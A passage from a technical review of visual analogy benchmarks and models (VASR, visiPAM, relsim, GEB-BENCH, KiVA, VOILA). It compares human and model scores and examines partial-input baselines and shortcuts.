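Crowdworkers solved about 4,200 of the problems, with five people on each. To qualify, they had to score at least 90% on ten difficult problems. At least three of the five agreed on 93% of the 2,539 candidate problems for the test set, compared with the 41% expected from random guessing. The majority chose the program's answer on 79% of the problems. The researchers discarded problems without a majority and kept 3,820, of which 2,350 form the test set.

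The correct answer in these validated problems is the one the majority chose. Where there was a majority, it agreed with the program 85% of the time, so in roughly 15% of the test problems the correct answer is a picture that the program had included as a distractor. A solver that identified every role correctly and followed the program's definition exactly would score about 85%.

The human score of 90% comes from a separate group, who worked on a tenth of the test set. Ten people answered each problem, and the researchers took the answer that at least six of them gave. The score therefore reflects a majority vote on problems that were kept because an earlier group agreed about them. A typical individual would probably do somewhat worse.

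The annotators also had help that the networks didn't. Their instructions listed the kinds of role that might change, and advised anyone who noticed several differences to "Search for the difference that allows you to choose a candidate", so people could use the options to decide what the relation was. Still, a gap of 35 points or more between people and the networks of 2022 is too large for these details to explain.

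### The networks of 2022

Four of the methods used embedding arithmetic without any training on analogies, each with a different image-recognition network. The researchers also tested these methods with eight answer options instead of four, which lowers chance accuracy from 25% to 12.5%. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Random distractors | Hard distractors | Random, eight options | Hard, eight options |
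|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, ViT | 86.0 | 50.3 | 78.7 | 27.7 |
| Arithmetic, Swin | 86.0 | 52.9 | 78.2 | 30.7 |
| Arithmetic, DeiT | 77.7 | 47.2 | 69.3 | 27.1 |
| Arithmetic, ConvNeXt | 79.0 | 51.2 | 70.2 | 29.1 |
| ZeroCap, answering through a caption | 70.0 | 38.9 | – | – |
| Predicted roles | 31.0 | 24.6 | – | – |
| Elimination of the most similar options | 0.9 | 23.4 | – | – |
| Classifier trained on A, B and C | 84.1 | 54.9 | – | – |
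| Classifier trained on the result of the arithmetic | 83.7 | 47.4 | – | – |

The elimination method discards the three options most similar to A, B and C and picks the remaining one. It was almost never right with random distractors, so the correct answer was nearly always among the three most similar options. High scores on that version therefore show little more than an ability to tell which pictures belong together.

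The method based on predicted roles reverses the way the program built the problems. A network labels the roles in every photograph, and the method then looks for an option that differs from C as B differs from A. Forbus and colleagues defended this approach of describing first and matching in a separate step. The method scored at chance on hard distractors, presumably because one wrong label in any of four photographs is enough to make the match fail.

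A classifier trained on 150,000 of the automatic problems scored only two points higher than the best untrained method. To check whether this was because the test set was deliberately unlike the training set, Bitton and colleagues also tested the classifier on a development set that was not selected that way. It scored 56.7%, hardly any better.

Going from four options to eight nearly halved scores with hard distractors but lowered them by only seven to nine points with random ones. A solver who spots the monkey in B and then guesses among the options that contain a monkey would be right half the time if two of four options contain one, and a quarter of the time if four of eight do. The untrained networks came close to this pattern, scoring 47% to 53% with four options and 27% to 31% with eight. The comparison is rough because the mix of distractors varies from problem to problem. Some of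 the added pictures may also be acceptable answers, because the annotators judged only the original four.

### Did the networks use the source pair?

Bitton and colleagues tested models that used only some of the input images. One baseline, which needed no training, picked the option whose ViT embedding was most similar to B's or to C's. They also trained classifiers on one or two of the three images.

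| Images used, besides the options | Random distractors | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained: A, B and C, by arithmetic | 86.0 | 50.3 |
| Untrained: B only | 84.4 | 45.8 |
| Untrained: C only | 77.6 | 24.7 |
| Trained: A, B and C | 84.1 | 54.9 |
| Trained: the best two images | 83.8 | 46.3 |
| Trained: the best single image, C | 82.1 | 44.8 |

The VASR paper concludes that VASR is difficult to solve with partial inputs. This is a fair description of the test, since the 45.8% scored with partial inputs is about half the human score. A solver that reached 90% would almost certainly have combined information from several images.

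The same figures reflect much less well on the networks. ViT beat chance by 25.3 points with all three images and by 20.8 points, or 82% as much, with B alone. A and C together therefore added only 4.5 points, which is probably a real difference, since it is about three standard errors with 2,350 test problems. On random distractors they added 1.6 points. Both readings can be true, because a high score on VASR would require more than a resemblance to B, and no network of 2022 had a high score.

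Similar totals don't prove that the arithmetic succeeded because of that resemblance, since the two methods could have solved different problems. The paper doesn't compare them item by item, but it does compare the untrained arithmetic with the trained classifier. Those two gave the same answer 40% of the time, and at least one was right on 76% of the problems. Both were therefore right on about 29%, close to the 28% expected if their successes were unrelated. Bitton and colleagues infer that the two had learned to solve analogies differently. If either had reliably found the relation, their correct answers would probably have overlapped more on the clearest problems.

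The trained classifiers provide the best evidence that the full source pair mattered, because adding the third image raised their score by 8.6 points. But a classifier trained on C alone scored 44.8%, even though picking the option most similar to C did no better than chance, so it must have learned something about how correct answers differ from wrong ones. It may have learned to pick the image that matches C in every respect but one. Most correct answers fit that description, and a classifier can identify them this way without seeing A or B.

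A more informative control would leave A out of the arithmetic and pick the option nearest to *f*(B) + *f*(C). Linzen's results show how well this shortcut can work on word analogies. Bitton and colleagues didn't report it for the untrained networks, so it is unclear whether subtracting A helped.

### Results by role

| | Agent | Item | Verb | Victim | Vehicle | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
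| Share of the test set | 34% | 24% | 16% | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Average share of the picture | 44% | 27% | – | 42% | 55% | 18% |
| People | 95% | 98% | 85% | 84% | 83% | 66% |
| Arithmetic, ViT | 50% | 48% | 49% | 48% | 56% | 58% |
| Trained classifier | 69% | 50% | 44% | 52% | 46% | 44% |

People did worst on tools, at 66%, while the untrained network did best on them, which narrowed the gap between the two to eight points. Tools take up the least space in the pictures, so people may have missed some of them. The human score is also uncertain because it probably rests on around 16 problems. The test set has 160 tool problems, and people attempted about a tenth of the set.

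Training helped mainly with agents, where the classifier gained 19 points. It lost between 5 and 14 points on verbs, vehicles and tools. Across all roles except agents, it scored about 48%, slightly below the 50% of the untrained arithmetic.

Bitton and colleagues doubt that agents did better because they are the most common type, since items are the second most common and did far worse. That argument works for the test set but not for the training set, which has about 83,000 problems with agents and 21,000 with items. Still, frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the score on victims rose by four points even though only 146 of the 150,000 training problems changed a victim. Victims are presumably often people or animals, as agents are, so practice on agents may have carried over. The researchers favour the explanation that changing the agent most resembles the networks' original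 training, which mostly used pictures of a single thing.

### Later networks, and the missing scores

The ViT embeddings contained more useful information than these methods extracted. Małkiński and Mańdziuk left the same ViT network unchanged and trained PoNG's comparison component on the network's embeddings. In 2025, PoNG reached 70.5% on hard distractors in the best of three runs and 69.5% on average, about 15 points above the 2022 classifier. Its best score with random distractors was 92.0%.

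PoNG uses the same weights to compare A with B as it does to compare C with the option, which suits analogies. Its improvement may come from better use of the relation, but a stronger network may also be better at combining B with C or at learning what correct answers tend to look like. Separating these explanations would require the partial-input control, which the paper does not report for VASR.

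An earlier experiment shows how much performance depends on pretrained embeddings. In *A Unified View of Abstract Visual Reasoning Problems*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024) drew each problem as a single image, with the answer options below the analogy, and trained networks to identify the correct option. The networks had to learn both visual features and how to compare them from the puzzles. Even with random distractors, the best network reached only 62.3% accuracy, and several stayed at chance. On the same version, choosing the option most similar to B using ViT embeddings had scored 84.4%.

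No recent vision-language model seems to have a separate VASR score. The published figures are for older image networks with a comparison added on top, so they don't show how well a current model would do.

The closest substitute is a pooled score. *Benchmarking Multi-Image Understanding in Vision and Language Models* (Zhao, Zong and colleagues, 2024) includes VASR problems in MIRB, a set of 925 questions that each involve several images. On the group of questions that contains the analogies, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 75.7% and the best open model, VILA-7B, scored 63.7%, where chance was 20.8%. But the same group includes questions about program code, plots and three-dimensional scenes, so GPT-4V could have scored almost anything on the analogies alone. Developers have since run newer models on MIRB, as in *InternVL3* (2025), but a single score for the whole set would have the same drawback.

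Zhao and colleagues also had the models reason step by step on several tasks, including the analogies, and found small gains at best and sometimes losses. For some of the other tasks, they checked whether a single image was enough to find the answer, but they left out the analogies because such questions naturally require comparing images. ViT scored 45.8% with B and the options, which suggests that a similar check, with one image of the analogy and all the options, would have been worthwhile.

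## Matching parts and shared logic between two images

In VASR and the tests before it, the solver infers a change or a rule from a source pair or a row of panels and applies it elsewhere. In other tests, the solver sees two images and decides which part of one corresponds to which part of the other, or whether the two share a pattern. Because no source pair shows a change to copy, the solver can rely only on how each image is organized.

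### How visiPAM pairs the parts of a chair and a horse

visiPAM, the part-matching model by Webb and colleagues, turns each object into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node is a part and has an embedding of what the part looks like. Each edge joins two parts and holds numbers for their positions relative to each other and to the object's centre. For photographs, some of these numbers are angles and others are distances across and up the picture.

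Let *M*(*i*, *i*′) be the strength, from 0 to 1, with which part *i* of the first object goes with part *i*′ of the second. Write *o* for the embedding of a part and *r* for the numbers on an edge. With *N* parts in each object, the model looks for the mapping *M* with the highest value of

(1 − *α*) Σ *M*(*i*, *i*′) *M*(*j*, *j*′) sim(*r*(*i*, *j*), *r*(*i*′, *j*′)) / *N*(*N* − 1)  +  *α* Σ *M*(*i*, *i*′) sim(*o*(*i*), *o*(*i*′)) / *N*,

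where sim is cosine similarity. The first sum rewards pairings that preserve spatial relations, and the second rewards pairings of parts that look alike. The weight *α* sets the balance between them. Webb and colleagues used 0.9 for photographs and 0.5 for 3D objects.

In a hypothetical example, a chair and a horse are shown in side view with three parts each, and an edge records only the direction from one part to another. The chair's seat is at (0, 2), its front leg at (1, 0) and its rear leg at (−1, 0). The horse's torso is at (0, 2), its front leg at (2, 0) and its hind leg at (−2, 0). Every chair leg has a similarity of 0.6 to every horse leg, the seat has a similarity of 0.3 to the torso, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1.

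| Chair part → horse part | Similarity of parts | Similarity of relations | Score, *α* = 1 | Score, *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat → torso, front leg → front leg, rear leg → hind leg | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Seat → torso, front leg → hind leg, rear leg → front leg | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Seat → front leg, front leg → torso, rear leg → hind leg | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

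Appearance rules out the last mapping but can't separate the first two, because all the legs look equally alike. The spatial relations settle it.

The number of possible one-to-one mappings grows from six for three parts to about 3.6 million for ten, so visiPAM adjusts the strengths of individual pairs of parts instead of trying every mapping. It starts every pair at a strength of 1/*N* and updates the strengths over 500 rounds. A pair gains strength if its two parts look alike and if their positions agree with the pairs that are already strong. The algorithm also gradually increases a preference for one-to-one mappings, which the Structure-Mapping Engine imposes as a fixed rule. At the end, visiPAM matches each part of the second object with its strongest partner in the first.

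The 3D version uses only the angles, which are the same in a mirror image, so the first two mappings in the table would tie. Another part, such as the chair's back, would be needed to break the tie.

### Cats, horses, cars and planes

In the photograph test, each image comes with the positions of its parts, so the model only has to match them. The original problems show two cats or two horses, with ten parts in each image. Webb and colleagues added pairs of cars, pairs of planes, and problems that match a cat to a horse. They compared visiPAM with the Structured Set Matching Network (SSMN), which was trained on 37,330 part-matching problems with cows, dogs, people and sheep. visiPAM had no training on part matching and used embeddings from iBOT, a network trained on unlabeled images.

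| Method | Two cats or two horses | Two cars or two planes | Cat to horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| visiPAM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
| visiPAM, appearance only | 55.5% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| visiPAM, spatial relations only | 47.8% | 63.7% | 51.5% |
| SSMN | 46.6% | – | – |
| Chance | 10% | 26% | 20% |

Using relations as well as appearance raises visiPAM's score by five to eight points. But visiPAM beat SSMN by nine points even without relations, so about half of its lead probably comes from better embeddings rather than from matching structure.

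The cat-to-horse score is surprisingly high for a comparison between species, probably partly because those problems use only the head, neck, torso and ears. They leave out the feet, which visiPAM often confused with each other in the original problems. Mixing up left and right parts accounts for a large share of its errors. The vehicle score in the table is the average of two very different results, 42.5% on planes and an implied 96.5% or so on cars. Planes appear in many poses, and a part's position in a flat picture is a poor guide to its position on the object.

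### Where people put the markers

The 3D test used eight chairs and eight animals, shown about 213 pixels high. On each trial, 41 people saw an object with two coloured markers and moved matching markers to the corresponding places on a second object. When both objects were chairs or both were animals, people placed markers an average of 8 pixels from the group's mean position. When one was a chair and the other an animal, the distance rose to 32 pixels. visiPAM showed the same pattern. Across all problems, its markers were 25 pixels from the human mean, compared with 20 for a typical person. Its 3D network was trained to label the parts of man-made objects, and its training data included no animals.

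Across problems, the model's distance from the human average correlated with people's own distance from it at *r* = 0.70. VisiPAM's answers therefore tended to be further from the average where people disagreed more, but the correlation doesn't show that they differed from it in the same direction as people's answers. When people split between two answers, as they did over the back of the chair, the average can fall between the two, where nobody put a marker. Webb and colleagues therefore also measured the distance to the nearest cluster of answers and found the same overall pattern.

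The comparison is less even because people saw flat pictures, while visiPAM received the 3D shapes. Participants could also leave a marker unplaced if they saw no analogy, and Webb and colleagues excluded 13 people who had moved no markers in at least one condition. The remaining sample may therefore over-represent people who are willing to look for analogies between unlike objects, such as a horse and a chair.

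visiPAM describes both objects before it compares them, and the comparison never changes the descriptions. It therefore leaves open the objection by Chalmers and colleagues that what one sees in a thing depends on what one compares it with. Webb and colleagues name feedback from the matching step to the vision step as future work.

### A part of one car and the same part of another

*Visual Analogy* (Ichien, Liu and colleagues, 2021) again uses the four-picture format, but the relation is between a whole and its part. A shows a car, B shows a region of it, such as the door and window, and C shows a different type of car. The correct D shows the same region of the car in C. One distractor shows the correct region of the wrong car. Another shows a slightly different region of the correct car. For example, if B contains the whole door and window, this distractor contains only a piece of them.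 The last distractor shows the wrong region of the wrong car.

The researchers gave 128 such problems to 79 people, each of whom solved 32, and to three models. People scored 61%, with individuals ranging from 9% to 97%. The Part-based Comparison Model (PCM) also scored 61%. It is a network trained to label each pixel of a car as one of 31 parts and to recognize the type of car. From its output, the researchers made a vector *f* for each picture, with the share of pixels in each of 13 broader parts and five numbers for the type of car. PCM chooses the D that maximizes

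cos( *f*(B) − *f*(A), *f*(D) − *f*(C) ).

VISALOGY used the same rule, but here each number has a clear meaning. If B shows a door and window, the offset from A to B is positive for those parts and negative for all others. The numbers for the type of car cancel when both pictures show the same type, so an option showing the wrong type leaves a remainder that lowers the cosine.

The other two models learned from 27,000 car analogies. The Siamese Network scored 38% and the Relation Network 53%. The researchers then removed A and C, the pictures of whole cars that defined the relation. The Siamese Network and PCM fell to chance, but the Relation Network still scored 53%, more than twice the chance level. A solver can beat chance without A and C by choosing the option that looks most like B but is not identical to it.

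PCM's errors also resembled people's. Both did worse when the two cars faced different ways, when the region was hidden in the picture of the whole car, and when the region was only a piece of a component. But PCM needs part labels for 30,000 training images, whereas people had a single practice problem with line drawings. Unlike visiPAM, which compares how parts are arranged, PCM records how much of each part is visible but not where the part is, so a car with its wheels on the roof could have the same vector as an ordinary one.

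### Better embeddings, and parts without names

Image networks have improved since visiPAM. *SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a harder task, using 100 categories of animals and objects. Given a point on one object, a network has to find the matching point anywhere in a second photograph. The method picks the location with the most similar embedding, without comparing spatial relations. An answer counts as correct if its distance from the true point is at most a tenth of the object's longer side.

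| What the network has to find | iBOT | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| The right type of part, such as any wheel | 55.2% | 78.9% |
| The exact part, such as the front left wheel | 39.6% | 60.4% |
| The exact part on a related category, such as from a car to a bus | 34.1% | 54.9% |

DINOv2's lead over iBOT is much larger than visiPAM's gain from spatial relations. But accuracy still drops from the type of part to the exact part, the same weakness that made visiPAM confuse left and right feet. When choosing only between parts of one type, DINOv2 scored 71.9% and the best network 76.8%, compared with 41% for chance. Running visiPAM's matching step on DINOv2's embeddings would show whether spatial relations can close the gap between type and exact part.

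Vision-language models are much worse at matching parts between photographs than the best image networks. Dünkel and colleagues marked four points on the second photograph, asked which one matched a given part, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose it under all four orderings of the options. The best of seven models scored 34.2% when the first photograph showed the part, and 54.0% when a phrase such as "front left wheel of a bus" replaced that photograph. All seven did better with the phrase. The image network DINOv2 scored 81.0% by picking the point with the most similar embedding.

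So these models find a part more easily from its name than from an example. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) tested whether names themselves help, using squiggles that had none. The researchers taught Qwen3-VL-2B a name for each squiggle by showing it one image at a time, so it got no practice comparing images. The model then matched squiggles across two images with 62.8% accuracy when the names were random and 86.0% when they were ordinary words. Without this training, the same model scored 31% on a similar test with four options in *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026).

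Zhang agrees that names help but denies that their absence explains the failures. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, matched 63% of shapes that have names and 41% of squiggles. In both cases, a simple classifier could read the right answer from the model's internal state about 20 percentage points more often than the model gave it. With parts of real objects in photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 44%, and training only 0.02% of its parameters added 25 to 28 points, which suggests that the model already contained much of the information.

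### Captions that leave out the objects

Part matching requires two objects with comparable parts, and a burning match and a ripening banana have hardly any. Nguyen and colleagues wanted a measure that would still count a row of burning matches as similar to a row of ripening bananas. They used anonymous captions, which describe the logic of an image but replace its objects with placeholders. Both rows could have the caption "transformation of {subject} over time".

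They built the dataset in three steps:

- They trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to pick out images with a pattern that could carry over to other images. It agreed with human judgments 93% of the time and selected 114,881 images from a large web collection.
- They collected 532 groups of two to ten images with the same logic by hand. A vision-language model wrote one anonymous caption for each group, and a person checked it.
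- They trained another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these groups to caption single images, then used it on the whole collection.

The similarity model, relsim, is also a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It turns an image into an embedding and is trained to bring that embedding closer to the embedding of the image's own caption and move it further from those of other captions. A text network that stays fixed during training produces the caption embeddings. The similarity of two images is the cosine between their relsim embeddings.

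To test it, the researchers had each method find the most similar image to each of 1,000 images, from a set of about 28,000. GPT-4o then rated the shared logic of each pair from 0 to 10.

| Method | What it compares | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Low-level appearance | 4.56 |
| Captions by the original Qwen | Text with text | 4.86 |
| DINO | Image embeddings learned without text | 5.14 |
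| Captions by the original Qwen, with CLIP | Text with images | 5.33 |
| CLIP | Image embeddings learned with captions | 5.91 |
| relsim | Image embeddings trained on anonymous captions | 6.77 |

LPIPS does not measure relations but still scored 4.56, so the ratings are hard to interpret without a score for randomly chosen images. The human comparison is easier to interpret. People saw an image with two matches, one from relsim and one from another method, and chose the match with the more similar logic or called it a tie. They preferred relsim's match in 42.5% to 60.7% of cases, depending on the other method.

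relsim also separates logic from appearance. On 200 hand-collected pairs of images that share an idea, the average similarity was 0.88 by relsim but 0.66 by CLIP. When image generators received one image of each pair and an instruction to carry its idea over, the results of two commercial models scored 0.82 and 0.84 by relsim, and those of three open models between 0.71 and 0.74.

### Visual structure, or its description?

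relsim's training never compares two images with each other. Two images end up close together because their captions have similar embeddings, so the captions decide what counts as shared structure. The caption about transformation covers both matches and bananas, but it doesn't specify which match corresponds to which banana. Nothing in the training requires relsim to work out such a correspondence, which is what visiPAM does. Some captions barely describe a relation at all. One of the examples is "A monochrome image with one {Object} highlighted in bright {Color}", which is closer to a style.

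Nguyen and colleagues argue that relational similarity needs knowledge as well as vision. As evidence, they report that CLIP and DINO improved when trained on the same captions but remained below relsim. The argument is plausible, since someone who doesn't know that matches burn down would see only a row of different sticks. But Qwen also differs from CLIP and DINO in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues found that text embeddings preserve far more analogies than image embeddings do, which is another reason to expect language to help.

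The low scores of the two caption methods don't establish that relsim learned more than its captions contain, because both methods used the original Qwen, which tended to name the objects in the images. A better control would caption every image with the trained captioner and compare only the text. If that scored close to 6.77, relsim would be little more than a fast way of comparing captions. For now, the results show that relsim can recognize which abstract description fits an image. This takes visual skill, but it isn't evidence that the model aligns the structure of one image with that of another.

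### One pattern as a scene, a story or a theorem

*GEB-BENCH* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps an abstract pattern constant and changes nearly everything else. Its 25 patterns, or motifs, include recursion, nesting, tiling and symmetry breaking. Each motif appears in simple diagrams, generated scenes, short stories and a mathematical statement. Tiling, for instance, can be a wall of identical cubbyholes or a story that repeats one sentence with different people and objects. The story's motif is in how it is told rather than in its plot.

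No task pairs one image with another. The tasks with images ask a model to name the motif in a picture, or to match a scene with one of four stories or mathematical statements. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Name the motif: diagram, 25 options | Name the motif: scene, 25 options | Name the motif: scene, four options | Match scene to story | Match scene to mathematical statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
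| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 66.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.7% | 77.6% | 88.1% | 71.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 82.9% | 44.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.6% | 72.9% | 81.9% | 43.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 81.6% | 60.5% | 81.4% | 39.5% | 54.8% |
| Chance | 4% | 4% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Realistic detail makes the motif harder to name. Accuracy fell from 100% to 76.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 80.0% to 49.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B between bare diagrams and cluttered, photorealistic scenes. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by only about five points.

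Models find it much harder to match a scene to a story than to name the scene's motif, and only part of this gap comes from difficulty naming the stories' motifs. Zhang and colleagues looked at the questions on which a model had correctly named the motifs of the scene and all four stories when shown each one separately. GPT-5.5 still chose the wrong story on 24% of these questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 28%. When a simple rule instead picked the story that the model had given the same label as the scene, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 84.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 67.1% to 89.5% for Gemini.

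Some of the scenes are ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra, acting as a reviewer, accepted only the intended motif for 39.0% of them and several motifs for another 45.2%. People chose only the intended motif for 78.6% of the 42 scenes they checked, but they could see the models' predictions. Ambiguity doesn't explain the gap between the two methods, because GPT-5.5 still scored 79.3% by direct matching and 97.6% by comparing labels on the scenes where the reviewer accepted only the intended motif.

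A likelier explanation is that the two methods involve different tasks. To name a motif, the model chooses from a list that describes the possible patterns. When asked directly for the story whose form best matches the image's structure, the model must decide without that list which of the scene's many patterns matters. When the researchers supplied the scene's motif and asked for the matching story, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 96.2%, and GPT-5.2 rose from 41.0% to 80.5%.

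## Identifying a change, then applying it: everyday objects and generated scenes

KiVA and VOILA return to the A:B::C:D format, but in both, the solver first answers a question about what changed from A to B, then applies the same change to C. If the final answer is wrong, the earlier answer gives some evidence about where the solver went wrong.

### Three questions about bowls and apples

KiVA, short for Kid-inspired Visual Analogies, has 4,300 problems, of which 1,400 are meant to be easy enough for a three-year-old. Yiu and colleagues built them from 3D models of household objects and things that young children commonly see. The 1,400 easier problems cover 14 changes, with 100 problems for each. An object can turn red, green or blue, double or halve in size, make a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn, or flip along one of two axes. One or two objects can also appear or disappear.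 The other 2,900 problems form KiVA-adults, which has 29 changes, including stretching, eighth turns and multiplication.

Suppose three bowls become two. In the first question, the solver picks the kind of change from options such as number, size and orientation, plus "No change" and "Doesn't apply". Only a solver who correctly picks number gets the second question, which is to identify the specific change, such as one object removed, two removed or one added.

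Everyone gets the third question, which asks which of three pairs of pictures of a new object shows the same change as the bowls. The pairs might show three apples becoming two, three becoming one and three becoming four. Yiu and colleagues put chance at 25% for the first question and 33% for the other two. The figure for the third question leaves out its "Doesn't apply" option, and a solver guessing among all four options would score 25%.

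### Adults, children and the models of 2023 and 2024

The final version of the paper, from 2025, shows its scores as graphs, so the table uses the exact figures from the first version, from 2024. The best model in that version was OpenAI's GPT-4V. All figures are percentages, and those for "how" cover only problems where the solver had answered "what" correctly.

| Kind of change | Adults: new object | Children: what | Children: how | Children: new object | GPT-4V: what | GPT-4V: how | GPT-4V: new object |
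|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 99.2 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 100 | 98.4 | 95.9 |
| Size | 97.5 | 95.0 | 81.6 | 90.0 | 94.7 | 99.6 | 77.3 |
| Number | 97.5 | 90.5 | 78.9 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 63.5 | 25.1 |
| Rotation | 92.4 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 99.6 | 65.1 | 28.9 |
| Reflection | 98.7 | 75.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 35.9 | 30.3 |

The children's scores have standard errors of three to eight points, so the smaller differences between them mean little. Two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS, scored between 28% and 37% on the third question for every kind of change, which is about chance.

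GPT-4V matched the children on colour and was better than they were at noticing that something had rotated. But on number, rotation and reflection, it chose the matching pair no more often than chance. The result for number is the strangest, because the task allows a shortcut. Both pairs start from the same number, so a solver could count two bowls in B and choose the pair that ends with two apples. GPT-4V's failure on number is therefore weak evidence of a specific difficulty with relations, since trouble with counting, or with keeping several pictures apart, would be enough to cause it.

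The same kind of shortcut may inflate the scores on colour, because the new colour is already visible in B. KiVA-adults changes the starting values, which matters for "becomes twice as big" but not for "becomes green". GPT-4V's colour score fell only from 95.9% to 92.7% there, while its size score fell from 77.3% to 53.7%. Some of the latter drop may come from the new stretching problems rather than the new starting sizes.

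For the final version, Yiu and colleagues added o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024, and tested 250 adults and 42 children aged three to five. Each child solved ten problems, two for each kind of change. o1 was the best model but did worse than the children on reflection and number. On KiVA-adults, it came close to adults only on colour. None of the ten children who tried KiVA-adults did better than chance. In the first version, adults scored between 84% and 98% on the third question.

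o1 tended to make more errors on the kinds of change that took adults longer and on which children made more mistakes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues, in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, found a more specific resemblance using a child-friendly set of ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. Children and adults outperformed most of the language models, but when young children and models got stuck, both sometimes fell back on copying part of the analogy.

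Yiu and colleagues also removed the change from a sample of problems, so that the object stayed the same. LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS always reported a change. GPT-4V correctly identified the lack of change only in the size problems. o1's verbal answers were all correct, but it had trouble picking the unchanged new object when the other options involved a reflection or a different number of objects.

### When the right rule doesn't lead to the right picture

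Multiplying the first two columns for GPT-4V gives an estimate of how often it identified the specific change. For rotation, that is 99.6% of 65.1%, or about 65% of the problems, yet it chose the right picture in only 29%. So in at least 36% of the rotation problems, GPT-4V described the change correctly and then picked the wrong picture. For number, the corresponding minimum is 22%. There is no such gap for reflection, because GPT-4V identified the specific flip in only 28% of the problems.

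Children show the reverse. For every kind of change, they chose the right picture more often than they answered both verbal questions correctly. For reflection, they got 80% of the pictures right but only about 68% of the descriptions. Perhaps young children can apply changes they can't yet describe, but lucky guesses would also produce a gap of about this size.

With o1, success on the third question was associated with success on the first two for all five kinds of change. With GPT-4V, this was true only for colour and size, the two kinds on which it did well. In another experiment, Yiu and colleagues gave the models the correct description of the change for a tenth of the problems about number, rotation and reflection. The models still mostly failed to choose the right picture, which is evidence against the idea that they fail to apply a rule because they haven't found it.

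Both results make sense if reading the pictures is a large part of the difficulty. The third question contains three more pairs of pictures, and the solver has to work out what changed in each. A model that recognizes rotations well will tend to get all three questions right, while one that recognizes them poorly gains little from being told that the top object made a quarter turn. If so, KiVA's third question tests perception repeatedly, as well as the application of a rule. Researchers still disagree about which stage is the weak one.

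Yiu and colleagues ran each problem three times with the options in a different order, and the models' answers also varied between runs. The models were most consistent on the first question and least consistent on the third, particularly for number, rotation and reflection. A model following a wrong rule, such as treating every half turn as a flip, should have chosen the same wrong picture each time, so the varying answers look more like guessing.

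To check whether the verbal questions helped or hindered, the researchers gave the third question alone to 200 more adults, 20 more children and o1. Adults were as accurate as before but slower, and children did worse, so the verbal questions had apparently helped people organize what they saw. For o1, the verbal questions made no difference on number problems, helped on rotation and hurt on reflection. The models did no better when they saw two solved examples, wrote code for the change, reviewed their own answers or wrote themselves instructions first.

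The researchers also tested a large vision model trained on images without any text, taking as its answer the picture it gave the highest probability of filling the empty space. It solved some of the analogies, so language isn't strictly necessary for them. Like the vision-language models, it did better on colour and size than on number and orientation. Training on text therefore can't be the only reason for that pattern.

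### A small network that nearly solves KiVA

In 2025, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley and Google DeepMind turned KiVA into a competition, with a test phase from July to October, according to the KiVA Challenge's *Terms and Conditions*. The competition had three levels: the original problems, problems in which one feature of the new object starts from a different value, and problems in which two features start from different values. The second-place entry scored 100%, 100% and 95% on these levels, or 95.9% overall.

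That entry is a network with 22.7 million parameters, tiny by comparison with GPT-4V. jsalvasoler (2025), in *A ViT-based Siamese Network for Visual Reasoning in the KiVA-ICCV Challenge*, explains that it began from the familiar idea of representing a change by the offset *f*(B) − *f*(A), which turned out to miss too much. The final version passes both pictures through the network together,

*t*(A, B) = *f*(A, B),

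so that each patch of A can be compared directly with each patch of B. The network then chooses the option D for which *t*(C, D) is most similar to *t*(A, B). This fits what Reed and colleagues had found ten years earlier, when a plain offset coped badly with rotation.

The entrant trained the network on about 1.3 million examples, nearly all newly drawn by KiVA's own program. The children had at most three attempts at a practice problem in which a dot was added to geometric shapes. The score of 95.9% shows that the pictures contain everything a solver needs and that a network can learn to compare them without words. Like the high scores on PGM, this score doesn't show what a model can do with kinds of problems it has not trained on.

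The general models in the KiVA paper date from 2023 and 2024, and vision models have improved a good deal since. *Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) mentions that KiVA was a guest track at a workshop mainly about video. On the workshop's own multiple-choice video questions, the best accuracy rose from 81.2% in 2025 to 91.4% a year later, according to *Perception Test 2026* (2026). Those questions cover skills such as counting objects, one of GPT-4V's weak points.

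Progress on geometry is harder to judge. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a test of visual properties that are hard to put into words, such as the exact curve of an edge. On a 280-question version that models answer by drawing, the image generator Nano Banana Pro solved 18.3% and GPT-Image-1.5 solved 9.8%. The difference between properties that are easy to describe in words and those that aren't resembles KiVA's contrast between colour and rotation, although BabyVision's tasks are not analogies.

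### VOILA: four rules and no options

KiVA's solvers choose from a list, but VOILA, by Yilmaz and colleagues, provides no list, so the solver has to say what D contains. The text-to-image model SDXL made the pictures from prompts such as "Two dogs walking". The prompts combine 14 subjects, such as hamsters and senior women, with 13 actions and numbers from one to four, for a total of 728 combinations. The researchers generated 30 images for each combination and kept 10 after removing faulty ones by hand.

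Each of the three properties follows one of four rules:

| Rule | What happens in A, B and C | What D should show | Properties it can govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | A and B are the same | The value in C | Number, subject, action |
| Change | A and B differ, and C is the same as A | The value in B | Subject, action |
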